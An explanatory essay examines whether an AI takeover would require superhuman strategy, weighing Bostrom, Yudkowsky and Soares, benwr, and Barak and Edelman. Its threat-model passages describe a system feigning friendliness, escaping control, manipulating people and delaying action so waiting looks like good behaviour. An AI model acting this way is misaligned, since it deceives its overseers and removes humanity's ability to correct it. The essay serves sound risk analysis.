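# Does an AI takeover require superhuman strategy?

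## What strategic competence means in arguments about AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot reverse it. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how likely this is, and even the most eminent disagree. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that LeCun has called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take it seriously.

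Money, computing hardware and political influence help with nearly any goal, so the worry is that an AI system that pursues goals may acquire them whatever those goals are. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. But a system that did seek power would still have to get it, and keep it against governments, companies and everyone else with a stake in stopping it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert assessment, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Strategic competence falls under capabilities. Many takeover scenarios assume a system that can out-plan organised opponents over months or years, often without explaining what that would involve.

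### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that automation has made too complicated for anyone to steer. He distinguishes three losses humanity might suffer. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement removes humanity's influence over the course of civilisation, which could happen even to people who remain comfortable and well fed.

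Losing control over humanity's future means permanent disenfranchisement, and permanence is hard to establish. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove recovery impossible. One must also explain why every realistic route to recovery has closed. Permanence also affects when a takeover is dated. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose their influence over what follows. An AI coup that people can still defeat is therefore not yet a takeover, even if everyone has noticed it. The loss of influence might stretch over several years.

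A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in power large enough to let its holder prevail over all opposition combined. Suppose a low-cost coach company enters a country where two established operators run the intercity routes and a transport regulator issues the licences. The newcomer may well beat either rival on price, but it would hold something like a decisive strategic advantage only if it could get its way against both rivals, the regulator, the courts, parliament and its own bank, all acting together. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage depends on circumstances: a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a dominant power might have to be safe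 from future attacks as well as present ones.

A takeover need not begin with one system in that position. Bales allows that several systems, each better than humans in a different field, could cooperate to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower course in which people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until the institutions that could take those decisions back no longer work. This slower course may need very little strategy from the machines, since strategic skill matters most when someone is trying to stop them.

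### Prediction, planning and adaptation

Strategic competence is the ability to model other actors, plan over long periods and revise the plan as those actors respond. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from technical problem-solving because, in strategy, other agents can oppose, redirect or interrupt what one does. Actors often have one of these abilities without the others. A polling institute can predict how people will vote without making long-term plans. A space agency can spend decades planning a mission to Saturn without having to respond to an opponent. A street trader can adapt every hour with very little planning.

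The coach company has to predict whether the established operators will cut their fares, how long they can afford to, and whether the regulator will see a fare war as good for passengers or as an abuse. Organisations are in some ways easier to predict than individuals, since a regulator follows published procedures. But its ruling may still depend on an election or on which official handles the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "theory of mind", the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning, among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. A system facing organised opponents would need this ability for committees and ministries too.

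Planning over long periods forces the company to commit before it knows the outcome. It signs depot leases and orders vehicles years before it learns whether passengers will come, and in the meantime fuel prices move and a new railway may open. A planner can estimate the odds of some of these events. Nobody can give sensible odds for events that nobody has thought of, and economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. According to the literature review in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), many strategy scholars expect AI to fail at handling this uncertainty. They think good strategy comes from seeing a situation in a new way, which pattern recognition cannot supply because past data do not contain it. This is a reasonable worry about systems that extrapolate, but it does not show that only human minds can produce a new way of seeing, and that claim can be tested.

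Then one of the established operators rents every bay at the central coach station, so the newcomer stops at a supermarket car park instead. The city council, under pressure from the operator, bans coaches there, and the newcomer makes a deal with a football club that has empty parking on weekdays. None of this was in any plan from the first year. Success now depends on how quickly the company notices each countermove, how much cash it has left, and how much its replies reveal about its next move.

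In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. They reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The same report estimated that the length of time agents can work alone had doubled every seven months since 2019, so this kind of judgement goes out of date quickly. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also called current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it took that judgement from the February report, so it should not count as separate evidence.

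### Closed games and open-ended contests

Much of the clearest evidence of machines beating people at strategy comes from games, which differ from the coach market in ways that affect how people and machines get good at them. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes two types of wargame, an exercise in which people practise decisions in a made-up crisis. In a quantitative wargame, each player picks from a set of discrete options and the rules determine what follows. In a qualitative wargame, players describe what they would do, which can be anything possible in real life. A closed game, of which chess is the standard example, is the extreme of the quantitative type. An open-ended setting is a contest with no fixed rules, move list, player list or end point.

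The rules of chess are fixed, but in the coach market the players also fight over the rules, and the regulator may rewrite the licence conditions precisely because the newcomer is doing well. Chess also gives the player a list of legal moves, usually a few dozen, and a program can search through them and the replies to each. Nobody could have listed the moves open to the coach company, because some of them, like using the football club's car park, had to be thought of first.

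Both players accept the result of a finished chess game, but if a coach company carries a fifth of the passengers after three years and owes a great deal of money, whether it is winning depends on whom one asks and when. Wargame designers face the same difficulty in their exercises. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites the US Naval War College's handbook, which distinguishes rigid adjudication, where predetermined rules and data settle what happened, from free adjudication, where umpires use professional judgement. Rigid adjudication reduces the umpires' bias but is less flexible. Where judgement decides, one method has every participant independently estimate the odds that a move succeeds. All reveal their numbers at once, and smaller groups use the median to limit the effect of one wild guess. This is a sensible way to keep an exercise going, but a program trained on such verdicts would learn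 what the participants believe about the world, including anything they are wrong about.

The largest difference may be that a chess program can play millions of games against copies of itself and learn from each loss. If the coach company enters the market and fails, its rivals will remember that attempt when it tries again. Hogan and Brennen value automated wargames because a scenario can run many times and show a spread of possible outcomes. But each run uses a model of the crisis, so an error in the model can affect every run.

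Chess always has the same two players, but a strategist in the coach market cannot know in advance which players to model. The market began with three companies and a regulator. A city council and a football club later became involved, and a foreign investor may yet buy one of the rival companies.

Many contests lie between these extremes. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, the rules fix what armies can do, but players can negotiate without restriction. An AI attempting a takeover in an open contest would lack the conditions under which game-playing programs became so strong, but it could also make moves that the defenders never imagined.

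### Equilibrium strategies and Elo ratings

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain what it means to play unbeatably. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. A player who picks each a third of the time earns

(1/3) × [(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r)] = 0,

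whatever r, p and s may be. No opponent can profit against this mix, and if both sides use it neither gains by departing alone. Game theorists call that an equilibrium strategy, or a Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash. The guarantee covers the average, and any single round can still go wrong.

A strategy that can't be beaten on average can still win far less often than another would. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses evenly at random among the three moves wins a third of the rounds against someone who always plays rock, loses a third and ties a third (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Playing paper every time would win every round, but a player who settles on paper starts losing every round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Exploiting a rival works only while the rival behaves as predicted. The same problem arises whenever a strategist tries to predict people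 who are also trying to predict the strategist.

The guarantee also requires a zero-sum game between two sides, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. When Facebook AI presented a program for six-player poker, its researchers said that all earlier AI breakthroughs in benchmark games, from checkers and Go to StarCraft 2, had come in zero-sum contests between two players or two teams. The coach market is not this kind of contest. Suppose the newcomer and one rival each choose between a coastal route and an inland one, and both lose money if they choose the same route. It is an equilibrium for the newcomer to take the coast and the rival to go inland, and so is the reverse. If the newcomer plays its part in the first equilibrium and the rival plays its part in the second, both end up on the coast and lose money, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy.

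The other tool measures strength. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess, is a number from which one can calculate the expected score between two players. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead yields about 0.99.

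The rating formula reduces strength to a single number, which can mislead. If three rock-paper-scissors players each always played a different move, they would get the same rating, and the formula would predict an even match between any two of them, although the result is certain. Ratings also require many games under the same rules with a score that everyone accepts, so nobody could compute one for coach companies. A program rated several hundred points above the best human will win nearly all its games against that human, but its rating doesn't measure how well it would do where there is no agreed score.

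### Sufficient, necessary, attainable

Bostrom counts strategizing among the "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have. In the demanding sense, a system is strategically superhuman if it is better than the best groups of humans at both reasoning about strategy and acting on it in the real world. Reasoning alone is not enough, because a planner may lack the permission needed to carry out even a perfect plan.

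Whether superhuman strategy matters for takeover involves three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones. The first is whether it is sufficient, so that a system with it would prevail even if it began with modest resources. The second is whether it is necessary. An AI whose strategy was only about as good as that of capable human organisations might still do well if it were also fast, numerous or already inside systems that people depend on, just as a mediocre company might do very well with unlimited cash and ten thousand drivers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no agreement among experts on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. The third question is whether superhuman strategy is attainable, given that open-ended contests supply neither the replays nor the clear scores from which game-playing programs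 learned.

Whether superhuman strategy is sufficient for takeover, whether it is necessary, and whether AI can attain it are separate questions. It might be sufficient but out of reach, in which case the classic takeover scenario is coherent but will not happen. It might also be unnecessary, in which case it would be a mistake to wait for signs of strategic genius before worrying.

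## The case that superhuman strategy would be decisive

### Bostrom's strategizing superpower

The view that a good enough strategist could win from modest beginnings owes a great deal to chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. There he describes "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, lists six of them and what each would be for:

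- intelligence amplification: raising the system's own intelligence
- strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation: getting out of human control, winning support and steering what people do
- hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control
- technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover

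An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that increasingly helps to improve itself, until it drives most of its own improvement and perhaps acquires any superpowers it lacked. It then settles on a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes control if it has to, and acts openly only at the end. Strategizing seems to matter most in the covert stage, when the system presumably can't yet beat everyone and must avoid giving people a reason to switch it off.

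In the same chapter, Bostrom asks what a "wise singleton" could do, an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. He thinks such an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only human intelligence. On this account, nobody controls everything today because everyone has rivals and coordinates badly. Strategizing is the item on the list that deals most directly with rivals.

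A system that could overcome opposition better than everyone else combined would win almost by definition, so the argument depends on showing that an AI could get that far ahead. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Brundage (2015) repeats in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom also argues that humans came to dominate other animals with only slightly expanded mental abilities, so a further expansion might bring another jump in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects, in a review that Grace quotes, that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without any such jump. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

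Members of Grace's reading group also disagreed about where human power came from. One attributed the enormous rise in human capabilities over the last 20,000 years to accumulated culture, since intelligence had changed too little to explain it. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet in a way chimpanzees never managed. If culture explains most of human power, a brilliant newcomer without allies or institutions may be weaker than its intelligence suggests, though an AI trained on human writing would at least start with much of the knowledge. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs the book's argument using a premise from chapter 6 that an early superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Brilliant strategy would supply only the cognitive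 means.

### Easy calls

People who doubt that an AI could take over often ask how it would win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer that we can predict the outcome without knowing the method. They think superintelligent systems would beat humanity as easily as modern programs beat the best human chess players. In their view, successful forecasting means finding the "easy calls". Lincoln Quirk quotes two of their examples in his review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* You will almost certainly not win a lottery, even though nobody can predict which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can trace its molecules.

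On the book's companion site, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they apply this to Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, yet they can easily predict that it will beat them. They likewise expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict what the systems will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

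Yudkowsky made this point years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay about the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose a weak player watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster and tries to guess each move. Whoever is to move, the weak player will guess the best move they can find. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore changes only their forecast of who will win, not their guess about any single move.

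In the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, which revisited the essay, a commenter objected that coins are predictable in the same way. Nobody can predict one fair toss, but over many tosses about half will be heads, and a coin is presumably not intelligent. The objection shows that outcomes can be predictable for quite different reasons. With coins and ice cubes, countless small accidents cancel out. A chess program wins because it chooses each move in response to its opponent's, steering back towards a won position whatever the opponent does. The lottery and the ice cube therefore illustrate that one can know an outcome without knowing the details, but they are no evidence about planners, so the rest of the argument depends on the chess example.

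### How far the chess comparison carries

People are sure Stockfish will win partly because they have seen it win so often, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system compete with governments. Yudkowsky defends the idea that minds can be ranked in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a vain club player who insists that chess skill is too complicated for anyone to be simply better than he is. A more sensible character answers that chess strength consists of many small skills, but when two players are clearly unequal, most of the small differences favor the same player. A rating can therefore predict results even though no single ability determines them.

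This is a good explanation of why ratings work. It suggests that, for strategy, one would have to check whether an agent that is better at predicting ministers is usually also better at persuading them and at changing course when they refuse. The visiting chess master in the parable is surprisingly cautious about this. He calls chess a "smaller universe" than the Earth, and says that in chess one player can be just better than another.

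Even superhuman chess programs have limits. The EA Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, lost 24 of 1,200 games against the Stockfish of its day. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, shows a blocked position where White's extra pieces are useless. A human sees at once that it is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule. Neither weakness would help an ordinary player much. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal put the chance of beating Stockfish from a level start at 1 in 1.3 million, a gap of roughly 2,450 Elo points, though titotal could win if the program had only a king.

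Luck, secrets and unequal resources matter more in the real world than in chess, which favours whoever already has the armies and factories. But the real world also allows more moves that nobody has thought of, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on these. Quirk reports that in a chapter called "We'd Lose", they guess that a superintelligence would attack with weird technology that people had not even thought possible, and compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns.

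The Aztec comparison is a different argument from the one about chess. Inventing something like a gun falls under what Bostrom calls technology research, while the chess comparison is about out-planning an opponent who has the same pieces. A reader could therefore find the Aztec comparison convincing and still think strategy is secondary. The Aztec case also doesn't isolate one advantage, because the Spanish were helped by thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

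*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, defines superintelligence as smarter than humanity collectively. According to Steven Adler's review, the definition includes surpassing people both at inventing technologies and at being able "to plan and strategize and plot". Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it, where steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A system that steers far better than all of humanity would tend to get its way almost by definition. Their prediction is therefore fairly safe for a system that surpasses everyone at nearly everything, but it is much less clear what follows for a system that excels only at strategy.

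Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic Adler mentions, fully expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory one day, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But he doubts that it could do extinction-level harm, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes that much difference. Chess can't show whether he is right, because the two sides start with equal forces and the outcome depends almost entirely on thinking.

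Another argument, which Quirk highlights, is that the AI would have many separate routes to victory and would need only one. If there were ten independent routes, each with a one-in-five chance, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This is a reasonable answer to critics who find a flaw in only one scenario. But real attempts would not be independent, because a failure would alert the defenders and a single obstacle, such as a shortage of reliable helpers, might block all ten routes.

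Quirk finds the chapter strong and agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he objects that its physics examples imply nearly as much confidence as we have in natural laws. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that predictions that seem easy can fail, and in their last chapter they cite Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

### Strategically superhuman agents

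Bostrom and Yudkowsky both treat strategy as one of a system's many talents. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user benwr, makes it central. The post criticises milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" because they are designed to be neutral about which capabilities matter. That neutrality is a defect for someone worried about losing control of AI, because an AI can make up for some of the abilities it lacks. For example, an AI that can't solve a Rubik's cube with its own hands can pay or persuade a person to do it.

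benwr argues that people should instead watch for "strategically superhuman AI agents", which surpass the best human groups at real-world strategic action. In today's world, benwr says, this takes at least three skills: predicting people and groups; planning over years while adapting, which includes acquiring resources; and social skill, which covers persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. Among humans, benwr expects world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen to have these skills.

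Two claims rest on this definition. The first is that existential risks from AI will come "no sooner than" agents that match humans strategically, and will probably follow soon after. The second is that if somebody builds a strategically superhuman agent with neither goals compatible with human interests nor enforced limits on its capabilities, humanity has lost on that day, and people would be "more like pawns than players" from then on, even if nothing dramatic happens for a while.

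Ozzie Gooen, who had written a related post on misconceptions about "AI intellectuals", was not convinced. He imagined making a small agent on his laptop that meets neither condition and fails to do much with the modest sum he gives it, and argued that humanity would surely not have lost yet. If limits on money and power count as enforced limits, he added, the condition excludes almost nothing, because nearly every system has limited money and power. He also guessed that early strategic agents would have only a small advantage, especially over humans with other AI tools, and he was suspicious of the assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts.

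benwr replied that the definition concerns strategic action in a particular situation. By that definition, an AI sealed inside a simulated world that can't affect the physical one has no strategic power, however clever it is. The laptop agent would be strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to act as effectively as the most capable human groups. Gooen remained unsure. He thought even those groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources, though he accepted that an AI with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

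The reply deals with the laptop case, but once the definition includes resources, a strategically superhuman agent is one that can already act more effectively than any human group, and calling it dangerous adds little. The "no sooner than" claim weakens in the same way. If an AI with mediocre judgement took over thanks to its speed or numbers, one could say afterwards that it must have been strategically capable in its situation, since it won. On that reading the claim can never be wrong, so it can't be used to warn of a takeover in advance.

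Beating the best group is different from beating all groups combined, so the claim about losing is not quite true by definition. Some government or alliance is presumably the most capable strategic actor on Earth, and it does not control humanity's future. So benwr needs a further reason to think that an AI that overtook the best human group would also overpower the rest. Self-improvement or easy copying might be that reason, but each would need its own argument.

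The definition would be more useful if it held resources fixed. An AI agent and a team of excellent human strategists would get the same budget, staff, legal powers and information, and the test would be which did better over several years. An agent that regularly won would be strategically superhuman in a sense that did not already include power. A clumsy but well-placed AI could then refute the "no sooner than" claim by taking over, and it would be an open question whether a brilliant agent could win from a small start. The standard would still move, since human groups get better as they adopt new tools. benwr accepts this, and concedes that the concept is as vague as the milestones it is meant to replace.

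The definition is still useful in practice if it includes resources, because it gives people a reason to look at what a system can access as well as how well it reasons. The projects that worry benwr most are attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents. Anyone who deployed such a system would probably give it the resources that come with the job.

### One ability or several, and when it would arrive

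Bostrom lists strategizing and social manipulation as separate superpowers, while benwr counts persuasion as part of strategic skill and says that skill is no more a single capability than intelligence is. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thinks of intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks because of many good "modules", so there is no single place to improve it. If strategy is like that, neither a developer nor an AI improving itself could raise it in one step. Its parts would improve separately, perhaps years apart.

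But these abilities don't make a strategist by themselves. The coach company could employ the best forecasters and negotiators in the country and still go bankrupt because nobody saw that it should give up the inland route to save cash for the coast. In a discussion in Grace's reading group, one member imagined a trading program that gathered trillions in wealth, and another answered that the world would shut the stock markets permanently rather than tolerate such dominance by a single actor. Such a program would be superhuman at finance and still lose everything because it had not considered how people would react. Strategy is probably best understood as a set of abilities and the judgement about when to use each. That judgement is worth little without the other abilities, but it may be the hardest part to train.

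Superhuman strategy could still come early. Many human skills are irrelevant to takeover, and benwr suspects that some of them are harder for AI than strategy is. If so, dangerous agents could appear while AI is still worse than people at plenty of ordinary work.

Superhuman strategy may arrive late because it would be hard to learn. An AI that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people mostly from records rather than real-time interaction, and plans that take years give feedback only after years. benwr thinks it possible in principle, though not plausible, that no system could reach superhuman strategy this way with realistic resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents lost track of long tasks, which fits a late arrival, at least for planning.

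In Bostrom's scenario, the order in which an AI gains its skills matters less, because strong AI research skills might let it build its own social skills, as Grace puts it, and presumably its strategic ones too. This assumes that self-improvement works well, and Brundage collects reasons for doubt. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology, a stand-in for effort, speeds up its progress. Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity that also limits human intelligence. Even if such a wall exists, it could be well above the human level.

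If strategic skill arrived late and in pieces, failed takeover attempts by half-competent agents might warn people of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their safety methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, and that the methods must then work on the first try. That prospect would be much less frightening if people could learn from failed attempts. But whether there are any depends partly on the AI's strategic skill, because an agent with poor judgement would act too soon and be noticed, while one with good judgement would wait, and its waiting would look like good behaviour.

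## The case that better foresight brings diminishing returns

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and benwr all assume that an AI would keep getting better results as its strategy improved. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the gains would soon shrink. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a system far better than all humans in many fields. But they doubt that such a system would gain much from "three-dimensional chess", their name for plans too deep for any human to follow.

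They go through Bostrom's superpowers with this in mind. In their view, hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and a company can employ brilliant engineers without letting them run it. They concentrate on strategizing instead.

### Humans with AI against AI alone

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Winning a chess game is short-term, and so is writing a program that meets a specification. Designing a bridge is also short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal requires planning comparable to taking over the world in time, complexity and number of actors. Raising a company's value over a decade is long-term, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until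 the company has carried it out.

Unlike a chess player alone at the board, people in a real conflict would use every tool they had, including AI. Barak and Edelman therefore argue that the fair comparison is between a long-term AI, perhaps with short-term AI tools, and humans who also have short-term AI. A takeover would then require both a powerful AI with long-term goals and several key fields in which only such AIs are powerful, so that anyone relying on short-term systems would fall badly behind.

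Suppose the coach company keeps its human chief executive but has AI systems write the timetables, set the fares and draft the licence applications. A rival replaces everyone with AI, including the chief executive. Barak and Edelman would expect the two firms to be about equally good at timetables and fares. Any advantage for the rival would have to come from its AI chief executive choosing better strategies, and they expect that advantage to be "much more muted, if any".

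Barak and Edelman describe two ways of using AI at the top of a company. An AI adviser simulates the consequences of a decision and recommends one, with a reason that a person can check, such as selling at a loss for a while to gain market share. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that can't be summarized this way. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every line of replies, and the only full explanation is a tree of moves too big for anyone to read. Such a system might tell the coach company to close its most profitable route with no visible benefit for six years. The owners would have to keep obeying without understanding why, since carrying out only half of the strategy might be worth nothing. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would agree to this. They can't rule out that an AI chief executive would have superhuman intuition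 instead, but they see no evidence for it in what deep learning has achieved.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also appeared on LessWrong, where one commenter answered with a dilemma about Amazon. Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, which would already be summaries of summaries. An AI chief executive could take in the raw data, which the commenter put at roughly 7.5 orders of magnitude more, or about 30 million times as much. The commenter argued that either a central decision-maker gains nothing from seeing all that data, which the commenter did not believe, or the short-term systems must find the patterns while the human merely signs off, in which case the company has built a long-term planner out of short-term parts.

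This is a good objection, because the adviser model depends on a human who can weigh the adviser's reasons. Barak and Edelman replied to another commenter that they never claimed an AI chief executive would be worse than a human one, only that it would not dominate the way a chess program dominates a human player. But chess is an awkward precedent for them. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would be superfluous. The human chief executive could become superfluous too, unless running a company differs from chess in a relevant way. They point to unpredictability as that difference.

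### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A weather model running on a supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather far better than the average for the date does, but it is hardly better than that average for a day three months from now. Barak and Edelman expect most forecasts about complicated human affairs to follow this pattern, with the error growing the further ahead they look, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated method. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can nearly answer, and "cloudlike" ones, which nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

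Some arithmetic shows why the far end is so stubborn. Let a forecaster begin with a small error e, let errors double every d days, and call the forecast useless once the error reaches a tolerable limit E. The forecast then lasts

T = d × log₂(E / e)

days. If errors double every 3 days and start at a thousandth of the tolerable error, T is 3 × 9.97, or about 30 days. Measuring ten times better gives 3 × log₂(10,000), or about 40 days. Every further tenfold improvement buys the same ten days, however good the forecaster already is. A forecast for a whole year would need a starting error some 4 × 10³⁶ times smaller than the tolerable one, and no amount of intelligence would supply measurements like that.

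Nobody has shown that politics or markets follow this formula. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean "chaotic" in the full technical sense, only that small differences at the start matter a great deal. Forecasting tournaments on political events give some evidence of where the limit lies. Even under the formula, a planner who found a way to make errors double every 6 days instead of every 3 could forecast 60 days ahead instead of 30 with the same measurements. Without that change, a 60-day forecast would take measurements a thousand times better. And a planner who reassesses every week never has to rely on a 30-day forecast. The coach company doesn't need to know in January what the regulator will decide in December, provided it can respond in December. So limited foresight is a strong argument against detailed plans that run for years, but a much weaker one against pursuing the same goal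 for years while changing the plan.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. Weather is chaotic within bounds. June temperatures vary around a long-run average, and a forecast made too far ahead can only predict that average. Wealth and technology have no such average. Economies have grown for long periods without leveling off, and although physics must eventually stop growth, humanity is far from that limit. Kosoy concluded that this leaves ample room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods.

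Barak answered that one can split the future into a trend, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic remainder that amounts to noise in the long run. He argued that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should do better over long periods, and he mentioned theorems to this effect in the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics. Kosoy found this suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She added that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from what the slow ones should do and work backwards to the fast ones.

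Another commenter pointed out that we can predict the Sun's remaining lifetime, some 7 to 8 billion years. But this example fits Barak's argument well, since anyone can look up the figure and nobody gains an advantage from it. Kosoy's argument requires slow processes that only someone extremely able could predict, such as perhaps which battery chemistry will be cheapest in fifteen years, while Barak's requires such cases to be rare. The exchange ended around then, and neither of them had counted any.

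A third commenter suggested a correction that seems right. Two forecasters of different ability will do about equally well on easy questions, because both get them right, and on hopeless ones, because little about them can be predicted. Their performance differs most on questions in between. On this account, making the best possible forecast still takes more and more skill as the horizon grows, but that forecast is worth less and less.

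### Staying one step ahead

Forecasting a year ahead may be unnecessary if an opponent can forecast only a week ahead. The commenter who brought up the Sun argued that one more day of reliable weather forecasts could greatly affect a military campaign, and that slightly better predictions of asset prices could make someone very rich. By the formula, if errors double every 3 days, one extra day requires a starting error only about a fifth smaller, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A one-day lead therefore takes only a small improvement, even though a year-long forecast is infeasible on these assumptions.

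How much a lead in forecasting matters depends on the contest. If a city auctions control of its only coach station for thirty years, a company that predicts its rival's bid slightly better could win all thirty years of control in an afternoon. But the rival would have AI too, and predicting a bid is the kind of short, checkable task for which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful. The company would therefore have to forecast better than people who also have good AI forecasts.

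A takeover would also involve more than one auction. An AI with a 60% chance of winning each of ten contests would win all ten only 0.6% of the time, but if it could lose a few and try again, a small edge would add up. So the reply about being one step ahead is stronger when the AI can recover from failures than when a single failure would get it noticed and switched off. One reader argued that human-level planning might be enough for deception and power-seeking. The authors replied that such an AI would be one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has them. That is reasonable to expect of a single AI without other advantages, but less so of one that people have already put in charge of a great deal.

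### Swedish test scores

The essay's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where Dal Bó and colleagues matched men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations. Barak and Edelman selected some of the results:

| Occupation | Test score, standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
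| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average chief executive of a large firm is at about the 80th percentile and the average doctor at about the 88th, although the chief executive earns three times as much. Barak and Edelman think that AI's main advantage over people will be processing a lot of information quickly, and that tests like these roughly measure this ability in humans. If this ability were what mattered most in leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They admit that companies might simply be hiring the wrong people, but they doubt that such a mistake would last when the job pays so well.

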